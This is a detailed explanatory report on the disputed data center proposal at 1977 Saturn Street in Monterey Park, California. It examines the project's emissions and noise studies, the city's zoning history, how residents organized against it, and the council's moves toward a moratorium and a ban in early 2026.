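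The electricity figure seems to be based on a cleaner grid than the one Edison had at the time. The study gives Edison's 2022 emissions as 552 pounds per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 438 GWh would produce about 110,000 tons. The lower figure works out to about 418 pounds per megawatt-hour, perhaps a forecast for 2027, when the building was due to open. The city expected emissions from electricity to fall to 62,657 tons by 2035 and to zero by 2045, in line with the state's clean power target.

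The city assessed these emissions by asking whether the project was consistent with state policy and the city's 2012 Climate Action Plan, rather than by comparing them with a numerical limit. It also argued that California's cap-and-trade program already limits emissions from power plants. That argument is reasonable for the state's total emissions, but it depends on the cap being tight enough to force cuts elsewhere when a large new customer increases electricity demand.

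### Noise

The 23 chillers on the roof would have run day and night, so their noise mattered more to the neighbors than an occasional generator test. The nearest homes were about 65 feet from the edge of the property, and some of them were uphill, where a rooftop screen blocks less of the sound.

Engineers usually measure such noise in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because people hear them less well. The scale is logarithmic. An increase of 3 decibels is barely noticeable, and an increase of 10 sounds roughly twice as loud.

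Monterey Park's noise limit for a home is the measured background level or a standard level of 55 dBA by day and 50 dBA at night, whichever is higher. *Noise and Vibration Analysis Memorandum* (Wyss and Pradhan, 2024), written for Kimley-Horn, found that the project would stay within the limits everywhere. Wyss and Pradhan relied on a computer model by the acoustics firm Veneklasen Associates, whose report they attached.

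The attached report shows that the margin was small. It includes results for two houses northwest of the site that are missing from the main table in the city's study.

| Location | Noise from the equipment (dBA) | Night limit (dBA) | Night limit for a tonal noise (dBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West edge of the site | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| Northeast edge of the site | 55 to 56 | 56 | 51 |
| Two houses to the northwest | 56 | 54, if the background noise is the same as at the west edge | 49 |

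Veneklasen judged the noise at the two houses acceptable because 56 dBA did not exceed "the ambient measured level of 56". But that night reading came from the other side of the property, near Orange Avenue. On the houses' side it was 54, and by that limit the equipment would have been 2 decibels too loud. The engineers took no measurements at the houses, so the true limit there could have been higher or lower.

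The city's code lowers the limit by 5 decibels if a noise has an audible tone, such as a hum or a whine. Fans and compressors often produce one. Veneklasen mentioned this rule at the start of its report but did not apply it to the results. If the chillers had hummed audibly, they would have broken the night limit at every location in the table, as the last column shows.

The model may also have overstated the noise, because it was run with all 23 chillers at full capacity through the night. Some of the chillers were spares, and cooler air would have reduced the work for the rest. A taller screen or quieter fans might have solved the remaining noise problems, but the city had not required the developer to fix them.

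The building could have stayed within the noise limit and still been audible. Two equal noises together are 3 decibels louder than one. If the background noise at a house was 54 dBA and the chillers alone produced 56 dBA there, the neighbors would have heard about 58 dBA.

Yang asked for a study of low-frequency hum, which can travel far and pass through walls. The city's model did not really cover this because it used A-weighting, which takes 26 decibels off a sound at 63 hertz, a deep hum, before adding it to the total. Yang also asked for estimates of the noise at nearby homes and at night, which were already in the 2024 study and its appendix.

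#### Generator noise

The city's code exempts generators from the noise limits during an emergency, so Wyss and Pradhan did not estimate how loud 12 of them would be. Residents therefore had no way to know how much noise the generators would make if the power failed at night.

Generator tests are not exempt. According to a note in the study, the daytime results include the two generators nearest to homes. But those results are identical to the results for nighttime, when no tests would take place, and Veneklasen reported results only for the rooftop equipment. The screen and enclosures might have made the generators too quiet to affect the total, but the results don't show that.

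Each generator would have been tested for 15 to 30 minutes a month. With one running at a time, residents would have heard three and a half to seven hours of testing a month from 14 generators, or six to twelve hours from 24.

#### Construction noise

The two years of construction would have been louder. The city estimated up to 67 dBA at homes to the west and 72 dBA at homes to the north during work on the power lines. It compared these levels with a federal guideline of 80 dBA because its own code sets no noise limit for construction during permitted hours.

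The noise estimate for the western homes places all the machinery 530 feet away, near the center of the site, which is sensible as an average. But a single bulldozer working along the boundary, 65 feet from a home, could have reached about 80 dBA by itself. Even at 65 feet, the strongest vibration would have been a fifth of the level the consultants considered significant.

### What would a full environmental report have added?

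A full environmental impact report (EIR) would have compared the project with alternatives, including the required option of leaving the site as it is. Others might have been a smaller data center, cleaner generators, batteries in place of some of the diesel, or a different use of the land. The council could then have seen what each option would cost and how much pollution or noise it would avoid.

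It could also have covered the second Saturn Park property. CEQA requires a city to consider a project's effects together with those of other likely projects nearby. The City of Monterey Park reported in 2024 that it expected no such projects within half a mile. By the following May, the developer was telling investors about plans for data centers on both of its properties. A second building of this size could have doubled the demand for electricity and added many more generators to the same neighborhood.

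The law allowed the city to estimate the generators' emissions and the noise at the two houses in the shorter document, but the city did not. An EIR makes such calculations harder to leave out because the city has to answer its critics in writing.

The gaps also made the shorter document vulnerable in court. Under CEQA, a city must prepare an EIR if there is substantial evidence for a fair argument that a project may have a significant effect, even if other evidence contradicts it. Opponents could have used the city's own noise data to make that argument.

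The council could have approved the data center despite significant effects identified in an EIR, if it found that the benefits outweighed them and that it had required all feasible measures to reduce them. With a taller noise screen, cleaner engines and a strict testing schedule, the project might have come through a full review with few serious problems apart from its electricity use.

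## How had the city's own rules come to allow data centers?

Saturn Park's zoning code had listed a "data processing facility" among its permitted uses since at least 2020, apparently without defining the term. In November 2024 the council defined the term narrowly and created a separate category, "data center," for larger facilities, allowed only with a development agreement. The council kept both categories when it rewrote the zone's rules in September 2025, less than five months before it voted to start drafting a ban.

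| Date | Act | Effect on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ordinance 2190 | Listed "data processing facility" as a permitted use in the zone |
| November 3, 2020 | Measure JJ | Designated Saturn Park for "Innovation/Technology" |
| 2023 | Marketplace Specific Plan | Expressly allowed data centers in another part of the city |
| June 18, 2024 | Ordinance 2245 | Paused new approvals in Saturn Park |
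| November 6 and 20, 2024 | Ordinances 2252 and 2253 | Defined the two categories and required a development agreement for data centers |
| September 17, 2025 | Ordinance 2270 | Rewrote the zone and kept the 2024 rules on data centers |

### Measure JJ and the Marketplace Specific Plan

The Land Use Element that the council adopted in December 2019 described Monterey Park as largely built out, so growth would have to come from a few vacant parcels and from replacing "aging or underperforming properties" (City of Monterey Park, 2019). A business park with an empty office building was an obvious candidate for replacement.

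Measure JJ renamed McCaslin Business Park "Saturn Park" and designated it "Innovation/Technology." Goal 25 of the plan directed the council to make it a "destination business park" for high-quality services, research and development, and "emerging industry jobs," according to the City of Monterey Park's *Ordinance No. 2270*. The measure also authorized the council to write zoning rules to carry out the plan.

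A data center fits the designation because it is technology, but it fits the goal less well, since the Saturn Street project would have created few permanent jobs. The city's summary of the goal does not mention data centers. Voters in 2020 seem to have neither approved data centers nor ruled them out, which left the choice to the council.

The council first allowed data centers outside Saturn Park. Hou told the council in *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026* that the Marketplace Specific Plan of 2023, which sets detailed rules for one part of the city, expressly allowed data centers as a primary use. This meant a data center could be the main business on a property there, rather than a server room for some other business. The council probably adopted the plan on June 21, 2023, the date to which it later made its ban retroactive. That was six months before the first version of StratCap's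 site plan for the Saturn Street project. Nobody seems to have proposed a data center in the Marketplace area.

### The 2024 pause

Saturn Park still needed new zoning. The Planning Commission held two meetings on the park's future in April 2024, and on May 22 the council created the Saturn Park Advisory Review Commission to gather residents' views. On June 18 the council stopped granting new land use approvals in the park while that work went on. This moratorium covered every kind of project, unlike the one the council adopted in January 2026.

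The pause was due to expire on August 2, and staff wanted to extend it by 10 months and 15 days, the longest first extension state law allows. Citizen Portal's *City Council Considers Controversial Moratorium Extension for Saturn Park* (2024), an AI-written summary of the July meeting, describes the developer's objections. Marsh warned that a long delay could stop StratCap from completing its purchase of the property by an August 30 deadline. Pugh asked for an exemption that would let the project proceed, and offered the development agreement in return.

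The advisory commission held four workshops between July 29 and August 29. At the last one, it voted 8-1 to recommend a wider range of permitted uses without removing any existing ones. It also wanted the city to consider the land above and west of Saturn Street separately from the land to the south. The proposed data center was in the upper area, nearer the houses.

### What was the difference between the two categories?

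On October 2, 2024, the council told staff to draft the wider zoning. It adopted rules for data centers within seven weeks, but the other changes took almost a year. *Monterey Park City Zoning Code*, a copy of the code on the private website Zoneomics, cites both Ordinance 2252 of November 6 and Ordinance 2253 of November 20 in its history notes for the data center rules. The first was probably an urgency ordinance and the second its regular counterpart, because a council normally cannot introduce and adopt a regular ordinance on the same night. If so, the first needed four of the council's five votes.

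These rules defined a data center as a building or group of buildings "located on one or more acres of land" and housing "a large group of networked computer systems" for "off-site and on-site users." It could include generators, cooling equipment, batteries and substations. A data processing facility occupied less than an acre and mainly handled the "processing, storage, and management of electronic data," typically "for on-site use."

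How the city classified a building determined whether the council could refuse it. Hou explained that staff could approve a data processing facility ministerially, without discretionary review, but a data center needed environmental review and a development agreement, which the council could reject. The city's code also required the agreement to identify how the public would benefit. At 15.8 acres, the Saturn Street project was clearly a data center.

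The one-acre threshold was odd because a data center's electricity use, exhaust and noise depend more on its equipment than on its land. The zone's floor area limit at the time allowed about 35,000 square feet of building on a lot just under an acre. If its computers were packed as densely as in the 2024 design for Saturn Street, that building could have held 5 to 6 MW of computing equipment. Its developer could have argued that it was a data processing facility even if all its customers were elsewhere, because the definition described on-site use as typical but didn't require it.

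The definitions also applied only in Saturn Park. The rules for an office zone elsewhere in the city still listed data processing facilities as a permitted use in April 2026, when, at a resident's request, staff recommended removing them from the list.

### Did the 2024 rules let data centers in?

That resident, an attorney who gave her name as Carrie, blamed the 2024 change for the whole dispute. In *City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026* (2026), she told the council that Saturn Park had allowed only data processing facilities until Ordinance 2253 added data centers, and asked for the ordinance's repeal. In April, Hou gave nearly the opposite account, saying the distinction between the two uses mattered because it gave the council discretion over buildings that staff might otherwise have had to approve.

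Each of them had a point. The old list of permitted uses also includes pager stores and video rentals, so whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking of a 50 MW building housing other companies' servers. But without a definition, a developer could have claimed that such a building was a data processing facility, and the city would have had to argue that it wasn't. Carrie seems to have seen this risk, since she asked the council to keep a definition of data processing facilities even if it repealed the rest.

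The risk was probably smaller at 1977 Saturn Street than Hou's account suggests, because the code requires a conditional use permit, which is discretionary, for any lot over an acre in Saturn Park. That requirement seems to date from 2020, so a large project would have needed the permit even without the new rules.

The 2024 rules explicitly allowed data centers in Saturn Park and gave the council firm control over each one. If the council had wanted no data centers, it could have defined data processing facilities narrowly and done nothing more, because the code prohibits any use it does not permit.

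Carrie also argued that Ordinance 2253 had been invalid from the start because it conflicted with the general plan. The plan includes policies on reducing pollution and protecting residents' health, and she said the city had described data centers in the ordinance as "energy hungry land uses." She was right that zoning is invalid from the moment a council adopts it if it conflicts with the general plan. But California courts defer to a council's judgment that the two are consistent unless no reasonable person could have reached it, and Monterey Park's plan also promotes technology, so the council had a reasonable case. Opponents also generally have only 90 days to sue over a zoning ordinance, and that period had ended for Ordinance 2253 almost a year before she spoke.

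Her complaint that residents had not known about the change was stronger. On October 24, the City of Monterey Park (2024) published notice of a hearing on "regulations governing data processing facilities." The notice mentioned data centers only in a paragraph explaining why the new rules needed no environmental study. (The city reasoned that changing the code would not itself change the environment, and that each future data center would get its own review.) The notice came 13 days before the hearing, three more than state law required, but a resident could easily have read it without realizing that the subject was large data centers.

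The hearing was also poorly timed for public debate. It was held on November 6, the day after the presidential election and the races for three of Monterey Park's five council seats. The City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2024-R97* (2024) lists Sanchez and Lo as the only candidates in their districts, so two of the three races offered little occasion to debate the city's plans.

### What did Ordinance 2270 change?

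City staff correctly dated the distinction to 2024. Ordinance 2270, which the council introduced on September 3, 2025 and adopted two weeks later, repeated the definitions of data centers and data processing facilities word for word and kept the requirement for a development agreement.

The ordinance's new provisions covered other uses, opening Saturn Park to light manufacturing, research laboratories, small breweries, trade schools and buildings that combine homes with businesses. The council presented these changes as a way to carry out Measure JJ and help with the housing shortage. Although the advisory commission had asked the city to consider the two sides of Saturn Street separately, the ordinance applied one list of permitted uses to the whole zone.

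Even so, the council endorsed the existing policy on data centers with this vote. The ordinance replaced the zone's entire chapter of the code, including the section that permitted them. Ngo, Wong, Sanchez, Lo and Yang all voted for it. They also adopted findings that the amendments would not harm surrounding properties and needed no environmental study beyond the one the city had certified for the Land Use Element in 2019. By then the Saturn Street application had been before the city for more than a year, so the permission already affected an actual proposal.

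The rewritten chapter still gave the council several reasons to refuse a data center. It prohibited any use whose noise, fumes or vibration "may be detrimental" to the health or peace of residents, and required soundproofing for outdoor machinery. Its list of permitted uses included data processing facilities but not data centers, which appeared only in a separate section near the end. That may be why Berger maintained in February 2026 that the project needed a zone change as well as a development agreement, while Pugh held that the code already permitted it.

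### How close did the project come to approval?

The environmental review and the zoning change moved forward together. The city released its draft mitigated negative declaration for comment six days before the council's November 2024 hearing on the data center rules. Carrie cited an objection to the project's water use from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, but most of the residents who later filled the council chamber did not know about the project until late 2025. Megan, who lived minutes from the site, told the council in February 2026 that she had found out in December through social media.

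HMC Capital completed its purchase the month after the council adopted the 2024 rules, which gives some further support to the company's claim that the city had encouraged it. The company had seen the council create a legal route for data centers in Saturn Park, built around the kind of agreement that its lawyer had proposed in July. But the council still had the final vote under that route and was free to approve or reject a project.

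For the hearing on November 19, 2025, staff prepared a report concluding that the project would have no significant environmental effects, and a draft ordinance for its possible approval. Pugh described both documents in the letter published with the City of Monterey Park's reply. In that reply, the city disputes his claim that it unlawfully reversed itself, but not his description of the documents.

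If the council had voted yes that night, the project would have needed a second vote, which could have come as early as December 3. A regular ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after the second vote, so HMC StratCap could have had a binding agreement by early January 2026.

The developer put off the hearing. Pugh asked for a postponement on November 14, five days beforehand, and again on December 3. HMC StratCap passed up two chances at a decision while it still had a favorable staff report, and the council never voted on the project.

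### Did the council vote for data centers before it voted against them?

Dave Jones, a resident of District 5, told the council in April that all its members had "voted for a data center before it voted against a data center." The council never voted for the Saturn Street project, but all five members who voted in February to start drafting a ban had voted in September for a zoning chapter that allowed data centers.

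The members could fairly answer that Ordinance 2270 was mostly about housing and new businesses, and that it allowed data centers only case by case, so they could still reject any particular one. But a citywide ban went much further than rejecting one project, and it reversed a policy that the same five members had reenacted that fall. Most of the facts about the project had been public since October 2024, and the main change since September was that more residents knew about them.

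## Who opposed the project, and how did they win a moratorium?

Organized opposition to the data center began in November 2025, when someone in a group on the messaging app Signal asked whether anybody knew about a data center proposal in Monterey Park. Nobody did, according to Resilience's *The ripple effects of organizing against data centers* (2026). The group monitored immigration enforcement in the San Gabriel Valley, and its members included Hrag Balian and Emily Chu, a married couple with backgrounds in technology. The couple read more than a thousand pages of documents, some obtained through public records requests. When they went to a hearing on the project, the council chambers were empty.

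This was probably the hearing set for November 19, because the next one, on December 3, filled the room. Balian and Chu took their findings to San Gabriel Valley (SGV) Progressive Action, a local group with roots in the Black Lives Matter movement, and with its backing they started No Data Center Monterey Park. *Rage against the machine* (Wang, 2026) describes a core of five residents who spread the news by word of mouth. CALÓ News names Steven Kung as another co-founder. Kung lived about 1,300 feet from the site and learned of the project in December, when his husband showed him a social media post by Progressive Action.

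Progressive Action already had volunteers, so the campaign could start quickly. Andrew Yip, one of its organizers, gave the "existing network of volunteers" much of the credit in L.A. TACO's *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026). Volunteers put out yard signs and knocked on doors through December and January, speaking Spanish, Chinese and English. They also held dozens of teach-ins on data centers and how to comment at a council meeting. One teach-in drew about 200 people. In Colorado Boulevard, a local publication, Je-Show Yang urged readers to attend the December hearing and ask detailed questions.

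The campaign's petition, Action Network's *No Data Centers in Monterey Park!*, appeared in English, Spanish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. It collected thousands of signatures, encouraged people to book private meetings with council members, and warned that any member who voted for the project would "face the consequences at the ballot box."

At first the petition demanded a full environmental impact report (EIR), which it said would "effectively shut this project down." But a council can still approve a project after an EIR, so when the developer agreed to prepare one, the campaign had won its main demand without stopping the project. After the January meeting, the organizers added a demand for a permanent ban.

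### What did opponents object to?

Most of the letters to the council were about health. Shen (2026), in *City Council Written Communication*, wrote that a corporation's money "isn't worth the health of the community." In another letter in the same collection, Evelyn Moreno described growing up in Southeast Los Angeles among neighbors with asthma and cancer, which she linked to nearby industry. She did not want her three children to live beside diesel generators, and she asked for an independent health assessment as well as an EIR. Other writers sent news stories about rare cancers and "forever chemicals" near data centers in other states.

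The petition's argument about noise was more careful. A constant hum can stay within the legal limit and still spoil people's sleep, so neighbors may still notice noise that a review finds "less than significant." This is a fair point about environmental review in general, and it holds even if the city's study contained no mistakes.

Residents also worried about the price and reliability of electricity. Barbara, a Monterey Park resident, told LA Public Press that blackouts were already so common that she taped her refrigerator shut to remind herself not to open it. Los Angeles Waterkeeper, an environmental group, supported a moratorium because it expected data centers to raise utility bills and strain water supplies, although the one proposed in Monterey Park would have used almost no water for cooling.

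Opponents also objected on economic grounds. Moreno called the 26 permanent jobs an unfair trade for the pollution and the possible loss in property values. Elizabeth Mercado, an El Monte resident, wrote that most of the benefits would go to an overseas investment firm.

Several organizers thought the developer had picked Monterey Park because of who lived there. Kung told LAist that the company saw "a small city full of Asians and Latinos" and assumed that nobody would resist, and Balian believed much the same. Neither produced evidence of the company's motives, and the upgraded substation near the site is enough to explain why a developer would want to build there. But the suspicion made sense to people who had heard nothing from the company about a project it had been planning for two years.

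### Did the city keep the project quiet?

Opponents blamed the council as much as the developer for inadequate notice. "I have dinner with you guys," Katherine Torres, president of the Monterey Park Women's Club, told council members in January. "Why didn't I know?" In KQED's *Data center debate front and center in many California cities* (2026), longtime resident Yun Wang accused the city of moving the project along under "cover of night."

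The city had in fact given formal notice several times:

| Date | Notice | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of May 2024 | Letters to Native American tribes | 30 days to ask for consultation |
| October 31, 2024 | Notice of the draft environmental study | About a month to comment |
| October 30, 2025 | Notice of the council hearing | 20 days before the hearing |

State law requires letters to tribes, such as the City of Monterey Park's *AB 52 Native American Consultation for the 1977 Saturn Data Center* (2024), so that the tribes can raise concerns about cultural sites. The October 2024 notice was for a wider audience, but the city addressed it to public agencies and "interested parties." The city used its *Notice of Completion & Environmental Document Transmittal* (2024) to file the study with a state office that circulates such documents. The comment period met the legal minimum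 of 30 days and ran through a presidential election and Thanksgiving.

These notices reached people who watch for them, such as Advocates for the Environment, which sent comments on December 2, the last day of the comment period. Ordinary residents rarely read such filings, and almost 11 months then passed before the notice of the council hearing.

The City of Monterey Park (2025) issued its notice 20 days before the hearing, twice what state law generally requires. It gave the building's address and size and said that, with some protective measures, the project would have no significant environmental impacts. It didn't mention the diesel generators or the electricity demand, the two facts most likely to have caught a neighbor's attention. According to the petition, the developer had submitted its revised design only three days before the notice appeared.

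The city posted and published the notice. For a hearing like this, California law also generally requires a city to mail notice to the owners of property within 300 feet. That would cover the houses along the site's edge but not Kung's, and it leaves out tenants. The notice was in English, which was another barrier in a largely Asian American and Hispanic city. Randye, who lived just over the border in Alhambra, asked three neighbors about the project, and none had heard of it.

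The city did not hide the project, and its public notices seem to have given people at least as much time as the law required. But meeting those requirements is a poor way to inform a whole city about a project of this size. The city or the developer could have held a public workshop, as the city had for the rezoning of Saturn Park, or mailed a leaflet in three languages.

### The developer asks for more time

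The council was due to hear the project on November 19, when very few people would probably have attended, but the developer asked for a delay and the hearing moved to December 3. On December 2, the developer's lawyer, James Pugh, sent the council an email with the subject line "Litigation Risk Letter." It contained a summary of the project that he described as "simple answers to recent questions."

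The next day he asked for another delay and promised that his client would inform the community of the project's "reality and facts." That evening, residents filled nearly every seat in the council chambers and stood along the walls and in the hallways. More than 200 people had emailed the city to oppose the data center. Bryan Marsh, the StratCap executive leading the project, said there had been "a lot of misinformation" about it and offered to hold public meetings. Mayor Elizabeth Yang agreed that the company needed to do more outreach, and the council postponed the hearing until January 21.

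Mayor Yang's second reason for waiting was that the city had asked the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) whether Council Member Thomas Wong could take part in decisions about the project. Wong worked for Southern California Edison, which would have sold the data center its power, and he had already stepped aside from those decisions. Some residents still saw him as a driving force behind the data center because he had served on the commission that advised the city on rezoning Saturn Park in 2024.

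Wong said this work had nothing to do with any particular data center. The FPPC, however, noted that the advisory commission had specifically recommended allowing data centers in the park. Wong could be right that he never worked on the Saturn Street project, but the rezoning was more closely tied to data centers than his account suggested. The FPPC gave no opinion on his past conduct.

The developer made its largest concession in a December letter. It volunteered to prepare an EIR, again committed itself to community outreach, and asked the council to "table consideration of the Project", with no new date. (The city attorney, Karl Berger, gave the letter's date as December 20, while the city's press release dates the request to December 19.) The offer came too late to calm the opposition, and it made the shorter study the developer had relied on until then look inadequate.

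The company was slow to do the outreach it had promised. When more than 100 people came to a teach-in that Progressive Action held in Barnes Park on January 10, the company had not yet scheduled a meeting of its own. At the January 21 council meeting, the company's representative, Laziza Lambert, handed out a flyer with an email address and said a website would follow within a week or two. Berger told Pugh on February 4 that "your client did nothing" to keep its promises. This was slightly unfair, given the flyer and Lambert's appearance, but the company still had not held a community meeting.

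The company planned meetings for February 28, twelve weeks after Marsh's promise and seven weeks after the teach-in in the same park. It had said in its December letter that it would work with the city to give the public adequate notice, but the City of Monterey Park (2026) complained that the company had not told the council or staff about the meetings.

### The January 21 meeting

With the project off the agenda, the data center item before the council on January 21 was Council Member Vinh Ngo's proposal for a 45-day moratorium. The proposal would also have required an EIR for any future data center development agreement.

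The date was also the third anniversary of a mass shooting in Monterey Park. The council observed a moment of silence and chose a design for a permanent memorial before it turned to data centers. By then 95 people had asked to speak, according to City Council Transcripts' *City Council Meeting Jan 21 2026* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Mayor Yang calculated that they would need eight hours at five minutes each. She set no time limit, but reminded the crowd that the council could not vote until everyone had finished. Hundreds of people had come, many from a rally outside, and staff opened the lobby for the overflow.

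At the start of the discussion, Wong explained why he could vote. Berger confirmed that the item concerned data centers in general and told the audience that the vote would not affect "a specific project." That distinction mattered for the conflict-of-interest rules, but it was hard to maintain in practice because the moratorium would stop the city from processing pending applications, and HMC StratCap's was the only one.

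A handful of people spoke in favor of the project. Vincent Chang, a lawyer and former city clerk, wrote one of the most substantial arguments against a moratorium. He thought the council was right to want an EIR and pointed out that the applicant had now agreed to one. He wrote that cities normally use moratoriums to deal with a rush of applications, and that using one against a single cooperating applicant would look unfair and invite legal trouble. He suggested letting the EIR go ahead while staff studied new rules for later projects. The council could still have rejected the data center afterward, with much better information.

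His plan depended on residents trusting the process, and few of those present did. By the fifth hour, nearly 80 people had spoken. When the council members spoke, Jose Sanchez, a known opponent of data centers, supported going beyond a temporary pause. Mayor Yang then joined him. She said that her mother and stepfather lived within a mile of the site and that she would not vote for something that would hurt her family. She was also disappointed by how little the developer had done to inform people.

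Wong moved to adopt an amended moratorium, Henry Lo seconded the motion, and all five members voted yes. They also told staff to use the 45 days to draft a permanent ban. "I am shocked and a little bit overjoyed," Kung said afterwards.

### What did the moratorium do?

The moratorium ran until March 7 and seems to have covered only Saturn Park at first. Berger described it that way at the meeting, and so did city staff in April, in a summary published by City Council Transcripts (2026). According to the same summary, the council later extended the moratorium to the whole city.

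The city justified the pause as time to write new rules. The City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium* (2026), issued the next day, said those rules "would prohibit data centers throughout Monterey Park." On February 5, the day after the developer threatened to sue, the city described the pause more neutrally, as a chance to evaluate "long-term policy options." State law requires a council to find an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare before it adopts such a moratorium, but the city named none in either announcement.

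By itself, the moratorium delayed the developer very little. The application was already on hold at the company's request, and an EIR would have taken far longer than 45 days. The instruction to draft a ban was much more serious for the project, because the developer could spend months on an EIR for a building the city no longer allowed.

### Why did the council turn so quickly?

The council adopted the moratorium only nine weeks after the November 19 hearing date. Residents and the developer agreed that public pressure was the main cause, but not on whether the council should have given in to it.

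Pugh wrote in February that the council had "flipped" without credible evidence, because its members felt politically threatened. The petition did contain a political threat, and Ngo's term was due to end that November, but this doesn't show that Ngo or anyone else acted only to win votes. Mayor Yang gave another explanation on the night, thanking residents for "feeding us good information." The council had also seen the chambers go from empty to overflowing, which was evidence of what their constituents wanted.

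The developer made the change easier by causing delays that gave the campaign nine weeks to organize, and by leaving the public argument to its opponents for most of that time. By offering an environmental impact report, it had also accepted that the project needed more study, so a council member could support a pause without rejecting the city's earlier work outright. A temporary moratorium also didn't require anyone to turn down $5 million a year that night.

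Pugh blamed "a vocal contingent of people that are lying loudly" about the project. Some of what opponents said was wrong. Resilience, for instance, reported their claim that cooling the servers would take 12 million gallons of water a year, but that figure was the city's estimate for the entire property, including landscaping. Other claims were open to dispute, such as the petition's statement that the applicant's consultants had written the environmental study. Pugh said the city had hired an independent firm. Developers commonly pay for these studies while the city supervises them, so each side may have been partly right.

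Mistakes like these don't show that anyone lied. Balian and Chu had read the documents, and several of the campaign's main points were sound, including the narrow margin on noise and the weakness of the shorter study. The company was also in the best position to correct errors, and it had promised to do so in early December.

Pugh also accused some opponents of threatening council members with violence. Wong confirmed in January that he had received "veiled and not-so-veiled threats," but attributed them to "very, very few" people and said the great majority meant well.

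In January, it was harder to tell whether the opponents represented the city's views. Ninety-five speakers are a tiny share of 60,000 residents, people with strong views are the most likely to sit through a five-hour meeting, and some of the people who wrote to the council lived in other cities. The June election was a much better test of public opinion, and 88 percent of voters sided with the campaign.

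## What did the council decide on February 4, 2026?

The council told staff to come back on March 4 with ways to ban data centers, including a ballot measure. It did not ban them that night, call an election or reject the Saturn Street project, which was not on the agenda. All five members voted for the motion just after midnight, following about four hours of testimony.

Under agenda item 9.A, which Council Member Vinh Ngo had proposed, city staff would draft a measure for voters that banned data centers throughout Monterey Park and also allowed homes in Saturn Park. This surprised people who had attended the January 21 meeting. Robert Castro, a retired electrician who lived less than a mile from the site, had gone home that night thinking "we won." On January 22, the city had announced that staff were preparing regulations to prohibit data centers (City of Monterey Park, 2026). The council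 could have adopted those regulations by itself.

De Anda reported that nearly 80 people came to voice their opposition. That number is probably too high, because Mayor Elizabeth Yang's count of about 80 speaker cards included cards from both sides, and some people went home before their turn.

### The unions' case

More than 50 union members attended, by one opponent's count. The speakers included electricians, carpenters, ironworkers, plumbers, sprinkler fitters and sheet metal workers. Most asked the council to let the environmental impact report (EIR) go ahead and to decide afterward. "If the EIR shows problems, that's that. We get it," said Jorge Hernandez of the electrical workers' union Local 11, according to *City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026*.

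This request was reasonable because the city's shorter study had left questions about noise and exhaust. But Hernandez made an EIR sound more decisive than it is, since an unfavorable one would not have required the council to reject the project. Many opponents also thought they already knew enough. Meredith Ahling, a resident with union members in her family, said people had seen what data centers did to other communities and did not need an EIR to know.

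The developer's representatives also asked for the EIR to proceed. Fabian Núñez, a former state legislator whose public affairs firm, Actum, worked for HMC StratCap, said the company had agreed to the review after hearing that opponents had demanded one at a community meeting. He got the timing wrong, since by his own account Actum joined in the first week of January, and the developer had made the offer in December.

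Laziza Lambert, also of Actum, said the team had visited more than 250 businesses and met hundreds of residents, most of whom wanted the EIR. Earlier in the evening, Hrag Balian had cited the campaign's petition, which had grown from 1,600 to almost 5,000 signatures in two weeks. Fewer than 2,000 of those signatures came from Monterey Park residents. Neither the residents Lambert's team met nor the people who signed the petition were a representative sample of the city.

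CREED LA, a coalition of construction unions, had changed its mind about the project. Its speaker said members "started as doubters and became believers" after studying the details. Steven Kung, the campaign's co-founder, said the coalition had earlier sent the city about 40 pages of criticism. He accused the developer of buying the coalition's support but gave no evidence. The change may have had more to do with a labor agreement. David Hanson of the United Association, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, said the unions had already signed a community workforce agreement, a contract that covers things like local hiring and wages.

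That signed agreement also made the unions' argument about jobs stronger than opponents acknowledged. Emily Chu, another of the campaign's founders, told union members that they could build whatever replaced the data center. Dave Jones, the District 5 resident, argued that housing would employ more of them for longer. Both may have been right, but nobody had proposed anything else for the empty property, and a future housing developer might not hire union labor.

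Some of the union members were also residents. Richard Chow, a sheet metal worker, said he was born at Monterey Park's Garfield Medical Center. He also said some colleagues had left early because they started work at 5 or 6 a.m. Paul Lang, a resident who belonged to two unions, opposed the data center. According to Streetsblog LA, union members felt disrespected by the booing, while residents felt the unions had packed the room for the developer.

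The unions repeated their case on April 20, when the council took up its own ban. HMC StratCap had withdrawn by then, so the speakers were defending data centers in general. Ralph Velador, representing a regional council of the Laborers' union, said in *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026* that it was unfair to ban projects before anyone had proposed them, and that "not every data center is a behemoth." This was a better argument against a citywide ban than anything the unions said in February, because most of the objections to the Saturn Street project concerned its size and its closeness to homes, and a much smaller building elsewhere might not have raised them.

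### Quiet neighbors or an airport?

Mark Rudholm, a longtime resident, had worked in data centers in Irvine, in downtown Los Angeles and near the city's main airport. He called them "quiet, secure, low-impact neighbors" and said the backup generators would be for emergencies, like those at Monterey Park's two hospitals and City Hall. Hanson said he had never heard the City Hall generator run.

Their experience shows that people can live near some data centers without noticing them. But Rudholm did not say how large his workplaces were or how close they were to homes, and one generator at City Hall is a poor comparison for the 24 large ones planned for Saturn Street.

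Castro had worked on generators and did not want to live near even occasional tests. He said operators run them every month and test them under load once a year. The city's noise study also assumed monthly tests. He was wrong to compare the site to an airport. He had heard that data center generators use jet engines, but the ones planned for Saturn Street were diesels.

Another resident, who gave his name as Sky, lived 50 to 100 feet from the corner of the property, worked from home and had a month-old baby. He said he would have to move if the city approved the project. Two girls showed the council an owl pellet with small bones in it and explained that the owls in their canyon hunt by hearing. They thought noise from the data center would drive the owls away and leave more rats.

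### Why did opponents distrust a ballot measure?

Many people who wanted a ban opposed putting it to a vote. Carrie, the attorney from District 5, called a ballot measure "very risky" because the developer could afford a much larger campaign than residents could. HMC StratCap was already running Facebook ads and sending people door to door. She said most voters lived far from the site and many spoke English as a second language, so they were unlikely to check the developer's claims against the city's documents. Chu expected the vote to be in November, which would give the company nine months to campaign.

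An election would also exclude some of the people affected. Samuel, an Australian who lived in District 5, paid taxes but could not vote because he was not a citizen. Casey Wong, a political organizer, pointed out that residents of neighboring Montebello would have no vote either, and feared that immigration agents would be at polling places.

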